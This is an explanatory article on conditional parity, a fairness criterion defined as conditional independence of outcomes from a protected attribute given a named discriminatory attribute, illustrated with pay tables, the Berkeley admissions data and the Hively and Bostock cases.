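# Conditional parity: non-discrimination as conditional independence, and why both the protected and the discriminatory attribute must be named

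## What comparison does a claim of discrimination make?

Conditional parity is a criterion for deciding whether a procedure discriminates between groups of people, such as women and men. A procedure satisfies it when people who are alike in the respects the decision maker is allowed to consider face the same distribution of outcomes, whichever group they belong to. The criterion comes from the study of algorithmic fairness, which tries to define exactly when an automated decision is free of discrimination, but it applies equally to decisions made by people. Ritov, Sun and Zhao gave it its name and general form in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning* (2017).

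They start from an ordinary complaint. A woman at a consulting firm says that the firm treats her worse than it treats men in her position. Suppose it pays her less. She is comparing herself with men and, less obviously, only with men in her own position, so she implicitly accepts that the firm may pay people in other positions differently. If she is an analyst, a male vice president's salary is no evidence for her case. In a grid of the staff with columns for women and men and rows for analysts, associates and vice presidents, she is comparing the two cells in the analyst row.

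A woman who compares her pay with that of every man at her firm is making a different complaint from one who compares it with that of only some of the men, such as those in the same job. The same payroll might support one complaint but not the other. Ritov and colleagues conclude that we need to name both the protected attribute and the discriminatory attribute to know which people to compare.

### The roles that attributes play

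Her pay is the *outcome*, x, which is what is being examined for discrimination. In other cases the outcome may be a hiring decision, an insurance price, a risk score or text generated by a language model. Sex is the *protected attribute*, a, which must make no difference to the outcome. According to *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, the course text for Stanford's MS&E 125, United States law protects race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, age and disability, though the exact list varies by statute. Position is the *discriminatory attribute*, z, on which the firm may base differences in pay.

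An attribute can have different roles in different claims. If the same woman complained that the firm had passed her over for promotion, position would be the outcome, and z would have to be something else, perhaps her performance reviews.

Her complaint leaves out most facts about the firm's employees, such as length of service, office and working hours. These attributes still affect the comparison, which averages over them using each group's own mix. Suppose the firm pays analysts with short service $60,000 and analysts with long service $80,000, women and men alike, and that three quarters of the female analysts but only one quarter of the male analysts have short service. Female analysts then earn $65,000 on average and male analysts $75,000. Her complaint allows only for position, so the $10,000 gap counts against the firm. If length of service were also a discriminatory attribute, the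 gap would vanish. The firm therefore gets no allowance for any attribute the complaint leaves out.

Experimenters can avoid this averaging. In a correspondence audit, they write pairs of applications that match except for a cue to the applicant's race or sex. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports an audit in which each language model judged 24,024 pairs of résumés, one from a Black and one from a White applicant. The audit measured the difference between the two callback rates. An employee who claims discrimination can compare herself only with her actual colleagues.

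The term "discriminatory attribute" is easy to misread. It means an attribute, z, on which the decision maker *may* discriminate, in the old sense of telling cases apart. Kamiran and Žliobaitė (2013), in *Explainable and Non-explainable Discrimination in Classification*, use "discriminatory" in the opposite sense, for gender and marital status, and treat education as a factor that can explain a difference. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, complained of the field's "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation", and the names for z are an example. Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, call it an "explanatory attribute", and Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, call it a "legitimate" factor. *Capuchin* (2019) uses "admissible",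 and *Fairness Under Composition* (2018) uses "qualifications". The "resolving variable" of *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) is closely related, but its meaning depends on a causal diagram.

The requirement also has several names. The survey *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) treats "conditional statistical parity" and "conditional discrimination-aware classification" as the same thing. The protected attribute is often called the "sensitive" attribute. Calling an attribute "legitimate" or "admissible" implies that somebody has approved it, and who may give that approval is a question of law and policy.

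### Independence within a group

Conditional parity is based on conditional independence, which can be explained with just a table of counts. Žliobaitė and colleagues invented a university with two programmes and 2,000 applicants, half of them women. The outcome is admission, the protected attribute is sex and the discriminatory attribute is the programme.

| Programme | Sex | Applicants | Admitted | Admission rate |
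|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Women | 800 | 160 | 20% |
| Medicine | Men | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Computer science | Women | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| Computer science | Men | 800 | 320 | 40% |
| Both together | Women | 1,000 | 240 | 24% |
| Both together | Men | 1,000 | 360 | 36% |

A probability here is a share of a group. The university admits 600 of its 2,000 applicants, so an applicant picked at random has a 30% probability of admission. A *conditional* probability is a share of a smaller group. Among applicants to medicine, the probability of admission is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. All the people who share one value of the discriminatory attribute form a *stratum*, so the applicants to medicine are one stratum and the applicants to computer science are another.

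Someone who knows nothing about an applicant should estimate the chance of admission at 30%. On learning the applicant's sex, they should lower the estimate to 24% for a woman or raise it to 36% for a man, so admission and sex are not independent. But if they already know that the applicant chose medicine, the estimate is 20% for either sex, and for computer science it is 40% for either sex. Admission is therefore conditionally independent of sex given the programme. This is written x ⊥ a | z, read as "x is independent of a, given z". The overall gap of 12 percentage points arises because four in five women applied to medicine, which admits a smaller share of its applicants.

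The condition has to hold in every stratum. In a second version of the example, medicine admits 15% of women and 25% of men, and computer science admits 35% of women and 45% of men. Conditional independence fails here because learning an applicant's sex helps the guesser even when the programme is already known.

Admission has only two possible results, so one rate describes each group completely. Salaries need a *conditional distribution*, which gives the share of, say, female analysts who earn each amount. Independence then requires the whole distribution to be the same for both groups. If every female analyst earned $70,000, while half of the male analysts earned $50,000 and half $90,000, the averages would match, but knowing an analyst's sex would still help predict whether that analyst earned more than $80,000.

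### Decisions that software makes

Claims of discrimination now often concern decisions that a computer makes or prepares. Stanford MS&E 125 lists résumé screening, credit scoring and the selection of people for welfare-fraud investigations as examples. The software applies a decision rule, which Corbett-Davies and colleagues define as a function that takes a person's visible attributes and returns the probability of some action, such as detaining a defendant before trial. An official can write such a rule by hand, but in machine learning a program derives it from records of past cases, typically a table with a row for each person and columns for the measurements and the outcome. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) describes the field's contribution as a growing set of methods for finding decision rules in large datasets. Training looks for a rule whose outputs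 fit the recorded outcomes well. The output is often a score, which a threshold turns into a yes or a no. If the records reflect biased decisions, a rule that fits them well will tend to repeat the bias. Amazon abandoned a résumé screener trained on years of male-dominated hiring after it turned out to disadvantage women (*Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, 2026).

Deleting the protected attribute from the inputs, a policy called functional blindness or fairness through unawareness, is not enough to rule out discrimination, because other attributes, called *proxies*, carry some of the same information. Ritov and colleagues point out, in discussing car insurance, that a driver's zip code is a good proxy for race in a segregated area. Weak proxies can also add up. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook by Barocas and his co-authors, gives the example of visits to Pinterest, which had a small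 correlation with being female in the United States. One such correlation is little help in guessing a person's gender, but a whole browsing history contains enough of them for a fairly accurate guess. A model trained without the gender column can therefore learn much the same rule from the other columns.

Public employers routinely redact names, gender and nationality from résumés, according to *Beyond the Name* (2026). *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) describes a check in which four language models guessed the gender and race of fictitious applicants. From the honorific and name alone, they identified gender in 99.9% of answers, which is unsurprising given the honorific. They recognised Arab names in 93.5% of answers but Black names in only 45.8%. When the models had the full application, including affiliations and languages that the researchers had chosen as cues, they identified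 Black applicants at least 98.5% of the time, so much of the signal for that group evidently lay outside the name.

Deleting the protected attribute can even coincide with a wider gap between groups. Stanford MS&E 125 simulated 5,000 people and fitted two models to predict an outcome such as loan repayment. The first model used the protected attribute, the person's true ability to repay and a proxy, and its average predictions for the two groups differed by 10.5 percentage points. The second used only the proxy, and the difference grew to 14.7 points. The second model also lost the measure of ability, so the whole increase cannot be attributed to deleting the protected attribute. But the model still produced different predictions for the two groups without using that attribute, and this could be discovered only by examining the predictions, not the list of inputs.

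### One notion among many definitions

People disagree about how to compare outcomes, and the best-known dispute is over COMPAS, a score that courts use to judge how likely a defendant is to reoffend. COMPAS does not use race as an input. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, the score had marked Black defendants as high risk about twice as often as White defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that about the same fraction of each group marked as high risk did reoffend. Both were right about the data, as Stanford MS&E 125 explains. ProPublica compared defendants who had all avoided reoffending, while Northpointe compared defendants who had all been marked as high risk.

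Meanwhile, researchers were producing many formal definitions of fairness. *Classification* mentions "dozens", and the website of *Fairness and machine learning* lists a 2018 tutorial titled "21 fairness definitions and their politics". Ritov and colleagues thought that having so many definitions made the research hard to apply, because practitioners had to choose from a growing list, often without a clear reason to prefer one. They looked for a single notion general enough to include many of the existing definitions and to suggest new ones.

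Comparing people within strata was not new. Žliobaitė and colleagues had argued in 2011 that only the part of a gap that other attributes don't explain should count as bad discrimination, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues listed conditional statistical parity as one of three popular definitions. Both works treated this kind of comparison as one option among several. In 2017, Ritov and colleagues made the broader claim that many of the alternatives have this same form and differ in what they take as the outcome and the discriminatory attribute. Their main lesson for practitioners was that any rigorous notion of non-discrimination has to specify the discriminatory attributes as well as the protected one. A year later, *Fairness Under Composition* adopted conditional parity as a general framework for definitions that compare groups.

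## How does conditional parity define non-discrimination?

Ritov and colleagues define conditional parity first for a single stratum and then for all strata. Pick one value of the discriminatory attribute, z₀, such as the position "analyst". The outcome x satisfies parity with respect to the protected attribute a, conditioned on z = z₀, if

ℒ(x | a = a₁, z = z₀) = ℒ(x | a = a₂, z = z₀) for any two values a₁ and a₂ of a.

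The symbol ℒ stands for "law", meaning distribution, so the equation means that within the stratum z₀ the outcome has the same distribution in every protected group. If the equation holds at every value of z, the outcome satisfies parity conditioned on z, which is the conditional independence x ⊥ a | z.

Suppose a firm with 100 men and 100 women pays yearly bonuses, and take the outcome to be whether a person receives one.

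| Post | Sex | Staff | Received a bonus | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | Men | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| Senior | Women | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Junior | Men | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Junior | Women | 80 | 8 | 10% |
| Both together | Men | 100 | 42 | 42% |
| Both together | Women | 100 | 18 | 18% |

Parity holds in senior posts and in junior posts, so it holds conditioned on post. If the firm had rewarded four junior men instead of two, the bonus rate for junior men would be 20%. Parity would still hold at z = senior, but it would fail at z = junior, so it would not hold conditioned on post. A firm that declares its whole bonus scheme free of discrimination is claiming parity in every stratum, while a senior woman who complains about her own bonus is making a claim only about the senior stratum.

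Some strata contain only one group. If every director is a man, we can't compare men and women among directors. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues, 2024) therefore imposes the condition only at values of z that occur in both groups. Under this rule, a firm where men and women never hold the same post passes regardless of what it pays them.

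### Demographic parity

Leaving out z gives *demographic parity*:

ℒ(x | a = a₁) = ℒ(x | a = a₂) for any two values a₁ and a₂ of a.

This amounts to putting everybody in one stratum. The bonus scheme fails the test because 42% of men and 18% of women receive a bonus. Vologdin, Tao and Gilad (2026), in *Measuring Database Unfairness via Dependency Quantification Under Differential Privacy*, cover both cases with one independence statement in which z, which they call the admissible attribute, may be absent.

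Ritov and colleagues consider demographic parity too coarse in general but suitable for sharing out public resources. Their example is admission to public secondary schools, where parents should be able to send their children to any school in the neighbourhood, whatever their background. A lottery among the applicants achieves this.

Neither condition implies the other, and overall rates can even favor one group while the rates within every stratum favor the other. In the bonus table, let s be the bonus rate in senior posts and j the rate in junior posts, each the same for men and women. The overall rate is then 0.8s + 0.2j for men and 0.2s + 0.8j for women, and these are equal only if s = j. To satisfy both conditions, the firm would therefore have to ignore seniority when awarding bonuses. With 60 bonuses to give, it would reward 30% of the staff in each post.

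### Comparing whole distributions

Two groups can have the same average outcome and still fail the requirement, as in the example of the analysts' salaries. Ghassemi and colleagues note that most earlier work measured violations by the difference or ratio of two averages, which is enough only when the outcome is binary.

When the outcome is a number, the requirement is met exactly when, at every possible cut-off, the groups have the same share of members at or below it. This is because a group's shares at all the cut-offs together determine its distribution of outcomes.

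Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, propose matching the groups only at a few chosen cut-offs or percentiles. They argue that full parity can make predictions much less accurate, and that regulators often look at a few summary figures anyway. For example, the European Union's Pay Transparency Directive and the United Kingdom's gender pay gap rules require employers to report medians and quartiles. The weaker requirement allows differences away from the chosen points, so two groups could have the same median and quartiles even if all the largest bonuses went to one of them.

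### Approximate parity

With 19 senior women instead of 20, the firm could not reward exactly half of them. This alone does not violate the definition, which concerns probabilities. *Fairness Under Composition*, in restating it, takes the probabilities over both the choice of a person and any randomness in the procedure. A firm that tossed a fair coin for each senior employee would satisfy exact parity even if the counts came out unequal. Few real procedures are so even-handed, however, and Ritov and colleagues also define an approximate version. Choose a distance d between distributions and a tolerance ε. The outcome satisfies ε-conditional parity at z₀ if

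d(ℒ(x | a = a₁, z = z₀), ℒ(x | a = a₂, z = z₀)) ≤ ε for any two values a₁ and a₂ of a.

One common choice for d is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. If 8 of the 20 senior women in the bonus table receive a bonus instead of 10, the probability of a bonus in senior posts is 0.50 for men and 0.40 for women, a difference of 0.10. The probabilities of no bonus, 0.50 and 0.60, also differ by 0.10. The distance is therefore 0.10 in senior posts and still zero in junior posts, so the scheme complies at every post if ε is 0.10 or more.

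Total variation ignores how far apart the outcomes are. If every female analyst earned $70,000 and every male analyst $70,001, the distance would be 1, its maximum. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (Wang, Zhang and Wong, 2026) uses the *Wasserstein distance* instead. For numerical outcomes, it compares the two groups percentile by percentile. Its simplest form is the average gap, here $1, and another form takes the largest gap at any percentile. A tolerance of zero again gives exact demographic parity, and a practitioner can raise it step by step to see how much accuracy the model loses at each level of parity.

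Ritov and colleagues require only that the distance d be symmetric, nonnegative, and zero between a distribution and itself. The absolute difference between two averages meets these conditions. Under that distance, an outcome with equal averages satisfies approximate parity with ε = 0 even when it fails exact parity. Saying that a system is "within ε" therefore means little without naming the distance.

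Each stratum has its own distance, and researchers disagree on how to combine them. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, use the largest gap in any stratum, while Vologdin and colleagues use the average over the strata. In the altered bonus table, the largest gap is 10 percentage points and the average gap is 5, since half the staff are in each kind of post. With a tolerance of 6 points, the firm fails by the first method and passes by the second.

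An average gap also depends on how the income groups are weighted. Ghassemi and colleagues describe a lender with ten times as many female applicants as male. Most of the women have high incomes and most of the men have low ones. The lender treats the sexes alike at high incomes but favours women at low incomes. Suppose, for example, that 900 of 1,000 women have high incomes, 90 of 100 men have low incomes, and the approval gap at low incomes is 20 points. Only 190 of the 1,100 applicants have low incomes, so weighting by headcount gives an average gap of about 3.5 points, even though 90% of the men face the 20-point gap. Weighting the income distributions of women and men equally raises the average to 10 points.

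*Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* (2026) treats the size of the tolerance ε, which the mathematics does not determine, as a matter for the application and for policy.

### What happens to a compliant outcome afterwards

Organisations usually process an outcome further, for instance by turning a score into a grade and the grade into a bonus. Ritov and colleagues point out that conditional parity still holds after such steps, because if x satisfies it, so does f(x) for any function f.

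The proof is short. Take any set B of values that f(x) might have, and let C contain every value of x that f turns into a member of B. Then f(x) is in B exactly when x is in C, so

P(f(x) in B | a₁, z₀) = P(x in C | a₁, z₀) = P(x in C | a₂, z₀) = P(f(x) in B | a₂, z₀).

The middle equality holds because x satisfies parity, and the outer two hold because their two sides describe the same event. Since B could be any set, f(x) has the same distribution in both groups. The function may also use z, which is constant within a stratum, and a random draw, such as a coin toss to break ties, as long as the draw is unrelated to x and a.

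*Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models* (2019) reaches the same conclusion for demographic parity using mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Processing a variable cannot increase what it reveals about group membership, so a variable that reveals nothing beforehand will still reveal nothing afterwards. The same reasoning applies when x is a vector of learned features. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) use it in that setting in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* and state that it depends on neither the later calculation nor its threshold taking the protected attribute as an input.

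A later step can break parity without using the protected attribute directly if it uses new information related to that attribute. Suppose the firm chooses the recipients as in the original table, without regard to working hours, but then pays only those who work full time. Nine in ten senior men work full time, but only half of senior women do. The firm now pays 36 of the 80 senior men (45%) and 5 of the 20 senior women (25%). The firm didn't look at anyone's sex, but the proof does not cover this case because payment depends on hours as well as on x.

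Repeating a decision that satisfies parity can also break parity. *Fairness Under Composition* gives an example with two groups in one stratum. Everyone in group B is moderately qualified and has a 75% chance of acceptance. In group A, half the people are weakly qualified and have a 50% chance, and the other half are highly qualified and certain to be accepted. For a single application, the acceptance rate is 75% in both groups. If everyone applies twice and needs only one acceptance, group B's rate rises to 1 − 0.25², or 93.75%. In group A, the weaker half now has a 75% chance and the stronger half still has a 100% chance, so the group's rate is 87.5%. The second decision is not a function of the first, because it depends on the applicants' qualifications again. If x had been each person's chance of acceptance, parity would have failed even for a single application, since the two groups'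 chances have the same average but different distributions.

Parity for f(x) also does not imply parity for x. If half of the senior men and half of the senior women receive a bonus, but the men's bonuses are all large and the women's are all small, then receiving a bonus satisfies parity but bonus size does not. Grazioso and colleagues warn against this kind of simplification, in which an auditor compares one category of a decision with all the others combined. They require equal rates for every category separately.

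Whether *approximate* parity survives processing depends on which distance is used to measure it. Total variation cannot grow, because every set of values of f(x) corresponds to a set of values of x that the original distance already covered. The Wasserstein distance can grow. If a lender required a salary of at least $70,001, all the male analysts in the earlier example would qualify and none of the women would, so a $1 pay gap would become a gap of 100 percentage points in access to loans.

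### Several protected attributes at once

The law protects several attributes, and checking them one at a time can miss discrimination against combinations of them. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a population with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, White men and White women, and a rule that accepts only Black men and White women.

| Acceptance rate | Men | Women | Both sexes |
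|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The rule satisfies parity for sex and for race, yet it rejects every Black woman and every White man. The same can happen within any stratum.

Conditional parity can cover combinations of sex and race if a stands for the pair (sex, race), which has four values here. Grazioso and colleagues do this by giving each combination its own code. Parity for the pair guarantees parity for sex and for race separately. For example, the rate for women is a weighted average of the rates for Black women and White women, so if all four groups have the same rate, any mixture of them has that rate too.

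Similar problems occur in real data. *Failing on Bias Mitigation* (2026) describes a neural network, trained on government data, that seemed fair to the category "Africa" as a whole but was significantly unfair to the subgroup "Africa Muslim". Checking a single attribute hid the problem in the same way, although the study measured differences in prediction errors rather than conditional parity.

The difficulty is that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of attributes, as *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) points out. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations, and dividing the staff into senior and junior posts doubles that to 2,048 cells. In a firm of 200 people, most of those cells would be empty. Kearns and colleagues weight each subgroup's gap by its size, so that very small groups count for little. They also check only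 subgroups that fairly simple rules can describe. Some restriction is unavoidable, because any classifier that makes mistakes is unfair to the group of people it got wrong. They proved that finding the violations is computationally hard in the worst case even with these limits, although standard learning methods worked in their experiment on a crime dataset with 18 protected attributes.

Combining protected attributes does not protect a group defined by an attribute left out of the combination. *Fairness Under Composition* describes an employer whose job advertisements reach too few women because sellers of household goods outbid it for new mothers. The employer raises its bids for women until qualified women and men see the advertisements at the same rate. Most of the additional viewers are women without young children, and new mothers still see the advertisements too rarely. To detect this,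 the employer would have to include parental status in *a*, but it may not have that data or the legal right to collect it.

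## Why is the verdict ambiguous until the discriminatory attribute is named?

In autumn 1973, the graduate division of the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Critics alleged bias against women. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell then compared women with men who had applied to the same department and, as Ritov and colleagues recount, found a "small but statistically significant bias in favor of women". Both findings describe the same applicants and decisions, but only the second comparison uses a discriminatory attribute, the department.

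### How the Berkeley gap reversed

Altogether, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied, according to DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*. Teaching notes from DePaul and the University of Pennsylvania reproduce the figures for six majors from a statistics textbook by Freedman, Pisani and Purves. The last row of the table is calculated from the other six rows.

| Major | Men applying | Women applying | Men admitted | Women admitted |
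|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 108 | 62% | 82% |
| B | 560 | 25 | 63% | 68% |
| C | 325 | 593 | 37% | 34% |
| D | 417 | 375 | 33% | 35% |
| E | 191 | 393 | 28% | 24% |
| F | 373 | 341 | 6% | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 1,835 | 45% | 30% |

Women had the higher admission rate in four of these majors, and men were ahead by three or four percentage points in the other two. Yet across all six majors, men were ahead by about 14 points, because men and women tended to apply to different majors. Majors A and B admitted more than 60% of their applicants. Just over half of the men applied to one of them, but only 7% of the women did. Most women applied to majors that rejected about two thirds of their applicants or more.

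Major A alone accounts for much of the gap. It admitted 82% of its female applicants and 62% of its male applicants, but only 6% of all the women had applied there, compared with 31% of the men. It therefore added about 5 points to the women's overall admission rate and about 19 points to the men's.

To remove the effect of these choices, we can give both sexes the same mix of majors. The University of Pennsylvania notes use the mix of all 4,526 applicants. About 21% of them applied to major A, so the men's and women's rates in A both get a weight of 21%. The other majors are weighted the same way. The adjusted rates are 39% for men and 43% for women, so the adjustment turns a 14-point gap in favour of men into a 4-point gap in favour of women.

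The size of that second gap depends on the weights. Almost all of it comes from major A, where women were 20 points ahead, because the differences in the other five majors nearly cancel out. If we weight by the women's own mix of majors instead, A counts for much less. At the men's admission rates, the six majors would have admitted about 556 of the 1,835 women, and they actually admitted about 557. So naming the department determines which applicants to compare, but we can still summarise the comparisons in a single number in more than one way. Across the whole graduate division, Bickel and his co-authors found few departments with a statistically significant imbalance, and about as many departments seemed to favour women as men.

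A further discriminatory attribute, such as the strength of the application, could change the verdict again, just as length of service did for the analysts' pay. If most of the women who applied to major A had strong applications and most of the men had weak ones, A could have admitted men and women at the same rate at each level of strength and still have admitted a larger share of the women overall.

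We can't determine from this arithmetic whether Berkeley was entitled to admit so few people to the majors that women preferred, because that depends on whether the department is a legitimate discriminatory attribute.

### Overall parity and parity within strata

Berkeley shows how much overall rates can differ from the rates within strata. The two are connected by a formula. Let B be any set of outcomes, such as "admitted". For a group a,

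P(x in B | a) = Σ P(x in B | a, z) · P(z | a),

where the sum runs over all values of z. In words, a group's overall rate is the average of its rates in the strata, weighted by the share of the group in each stratum. Two groups can therefore have different overall rates for two reasons. They may have different rates within strata, or they may be spread differently across the strata.

If parity holds given z, the first reason disappears, because P(x in B | a, z) is the same for every group and we can write it as P(x in B | z). If z is also independent of a, so does the second, because P(z | a) = P(z). The formula then becomes

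P(x in B | a) = Σ P(x in B | z) · P(z).

The right-hand side no longer contains a, so every group has the same overall rate. Since B could be any set of outcomes, the whole distribution of x is the same in every group. Conditional parity therefore implies demographic parity whenever the discriminatory attribute is independent of the protected one. For example, if Berkeley had assigned applicants to majors by lottery, equal treatment within each major would have produced equal overall admission rates, apart from chance.

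When there are only two strata, the overall gap has a simple form. Suppose that parity holds within both strata, that the decision maker accepts a share r₁ of people in one stratum and r₂ in the other, and that a share m of the men and w of the women are in the first stratum. Then the gap between men and women overall is

(m − w) × (r₁ − r₂).

In the previous section's table of bonuses, the gap is (0.8 − 0.2) × (0.5 − 0.1), or 24 percentage points. It is zero only if men and women are distributed the same way across the two strata or both strata have the same rate.

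With three or more strata, differences in how the groups are distributed across them can also cancel out. Suppose three departments admit 10%, 20% and 30% of their applicants, regardless of sex. All the men apply to the middle one, while half of the women apply to the strictest and half to the most lenient. Both sexes then have an overall admission rate of 20%. Independence between z and a is enough to carry parity from the strata to the whole, but, as this example shows, it is not necessary.

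The reverse implication fails even when z is independent of a. Take two departments with 50 male and 50 female applicants each.

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30 of 50 (60%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Second | 10 of 50 (20%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Both together | 40 of 100 (40%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |

The university as a whole satisfies demographic parity, but women who applied to the first department had a worse chance of admission than men, and the reverse was true in the second. Ritov and colleagues consider such exact cancellation rare in practice. They mention it because it shows that neither condition is stricter than the other, so an auditor cannot just choose the stricter one to be safe.

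Near-cancellation, or even overcompensation, occurs in discrimination disputes. In *Phillips v. Martin Marietta Corp.* (1971), a company allegedly refused to hire women with young children but hired men with children of the same age. One of its defences was that it tended to favour women over men in hiring overall. The United States Supreme Court recalled in *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020) that this defence had failed to persuade it. Women would have come out ahead in a comparison of all applicants, but a comparison among parents of young children showed that the company shut women out.

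### Two employers and one table

In the Berkeley figures, it is clear what a person's department is and what it means to compare people within one. Disputes about sexual orientation are harder because the parties disagree about what it means to change a person's sex and keep everything else the same.

Kimberly Hively, who is openly lesbian, began teaching part-time at Ivy Tech Community College in 2000. Between 2009 and 2014 she applied unsuccessfully for at least six full-time posts, and in July 2014 the college did not renew her part-time contract. She sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits employers from discriminating because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin but does not list sexual orientation. A trial judge dismissed her case. In *Hively v. Ivy Tech Community College of Indiana* (2017), the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit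 voted eight to three to reinstate it. In the majority's view, it is "actually impossible" for an employer to treat people worse for their sexual orientation without also committing sex discrimination.

Ritov and colleagues dispute that sentence. They let the protected attribute, a, be a person's sex and the discriminatory attribute, z, be the sex that person is attracted to. Their table has sex in the columns and z in the rows. The version below adds invented numbers for a firm with 100 women and 100 men.

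| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Attracted to women | 5 lesbians | 95 straight men |
| Attracted to men | 95 straight women | 5 gay men |

On their account, an employer avoids sex discrimination by treating the two cells in each row equally, and avoids sexual orientation discrimination by treating the two cells in each column equally. They conclude that an employer can discriminate on orientation without discriminating on sex.

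Whether that is right depends on the employer. Suppose firm G dismisses gay men and lesbians, while firm W dismisses everyone attracted to women.

Firm G dismisses the women and keeps the men among people attracted to women, and does the reverse among people attracted to men. Dismissal depends on sex within both groups, so firm G does not satisfy parity for sex given the sex to which a person is attracted. If z is sexual orientation instead, firm G passes, because it dismisses every gay person and no straight person, regardless of sex.

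Firm W dismisses everyone in the top row and no one in the bottom row, so it passes if z is the sex a person is attracted to. If z is sexual orientation, it fails in both strata, because it dismisses the women and keeps the men among gay people, and dismisses the men and keeps the women among straight people.

| Discriminatory attribute | Firm G: dismisses gay men and lesbians | Firm W: dismisses everyone attracted to women |
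|---|---|---|
| None | Passes (5% of women, 5% of men) | Fails (5% of women, 95% of men) |
| Sex to which a person is attracted | Fails | Passes |
| Sexual orientation | Passes | Fails |

The protected attribute is sex throughout. Switching between the discriminatory attributes in the lower two rows reverses the verdict on both firms.

Ritov and colleagues' claim is true of firm W, which treats men and women alike within each row but treats lesbians worse than straight women, and straight men worse than gay men. The claim is false of firm G, which discriminates on sex as well as on orientation under the z that Ritov and colleagues chose. Hively alleged a policy like firm G's. So the table refutes the judges' sentence if the sentence is read as covering every conceivable policy, but supports it for the kind of policy in dispute.

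Saying that firm W "discriminates on sexual orientation" is as incomplete as saying that a firm "discriminates on sex", because neither statement names the discriminatory attribute. Comparing people within columns makes sex the discriminatory attribute when orientation is the protected one. Without any discriminatory attribute, firm W would pass, because it dismisses half of each group: 5 of the 10 gay employees and 95 of the 190 straight ones.

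The usual way to settle such a question, holding everything constant except sex, is impossible here because any two of sex, sexual orientation and the sex to which a person is attracted determine the third. Ritov and colleagues observe that a lesbian employee, if imagined as male, cannot keep both her orientation and the sex to which she is attracted. Using both of these as discriminatory attributes does not help, because each stratum then contains only one sex. For example, everyone who is gay and attracted to women is a woman, and everyone who is gay and attracted to men is a man. Every policy therefore passes, as in the firm where men and women never hold the same post.

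The table also leaves out bisexual people, who would form a third row, with women in one cell and men in the other. An employer who dismissed all of them and no one else would treat the sexes alike within every row, and so would pass whether z was sexual orientation or the sex or sexes to which a person is attracted. The comparison that firm G fails would therefore show no sex discrimination in this policy if it were applied mechanically.

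### What the judges held constant

The majority and the dissent in *Hively* disagreed over which of these comparisons to use. Chief Judge Wood, writing for the majority, imagined Hively as a man and kept her partner's sex the same, which is the comparison within a row. Hively alleged that a man with a female partner would have been promoted, so her sex made the difference. The dissenting judges wanted to control for sexual orientation, which would mean comparing a lesbian with a gay man. Wood replied that this assumed what it was meant to prove, since the question was whether discrimination based on orientation is a form of sex discrimination.

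That reply has some force, but a similar objection applies to holding the partner's sex constant, which presupposes that the employer's rule is about partners of a given sex rather than about same-sex partners. Judge Sykes described the rule in the second way in her dissent. She argued that an employer who refuses to hire gay people does not exclude gay men for being men or lesbians for being women, and that his motive has nothing to do with the applicant's sex.

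The majority's better argument was an analogy to *Loving v. Virginia* (1967), in which the Supreme Court struck down Virginia's ban on interracial marriage even though the state punished the Black and White partners equally. The Seventh Circuit pointed out that one could defend such a ban by holding constant a person's attraction to people of another race, since everyone with that attraction faced the same prohibition, whatever their own race. Under conditional parity, the ban fails parity for race if z is the partner's race and passes if z is whether the partner's race differs from one's own, but the Supreme Court rejected the second approach in *Loving*.

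Three years after *Hively*, the Supreme Court took up the question in *Bostock*. Clayton County, Georgia, fired Gerald Bostock, a child welfare advocate, shortly after he joined a gay softball league. Donald Zarda, a skydiving instructor, was fired days after mentioning that he was gay. A funeral home fired Aimee Stephens, who had presented as a man when she was hired, after she wrote that she planned to live and work as a woman. The Court held, six to three, that an employer who fires someone merely for being gay or transgender violates Title VII.

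Justice Gorsuch's majority opinion accepted for the sake of argument that "sex" in the statute means only biological sex. It then asked whether sex was a *but-for* cause of the dismissal, meaning that the dismissal would not have happened without it. The test is to change one thing at a time and see whether the result changes. Gorsuch described two employees who are both attracted to men and, in the employer's mind, identical except that one is a man and the other a woman. If the employer dismisses only the man, it does so for a trait it tolerates in the woman. For Stephens, the opinion similarly compares a person identified as male at birth who now identifies as female with an otherwise identical employee identified as female at birth.

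This test is about causes and individuals, whereas conditional parity compares distributions of outcomes. The two give the same answer for firms G and W because each firm treats everyone in a cell of the table the same way, so changing a person's sex has the same effect as moving them to the neighbouring cell. They can give different answers in other cases, which is one reason for the causal definitions that a later section describes.

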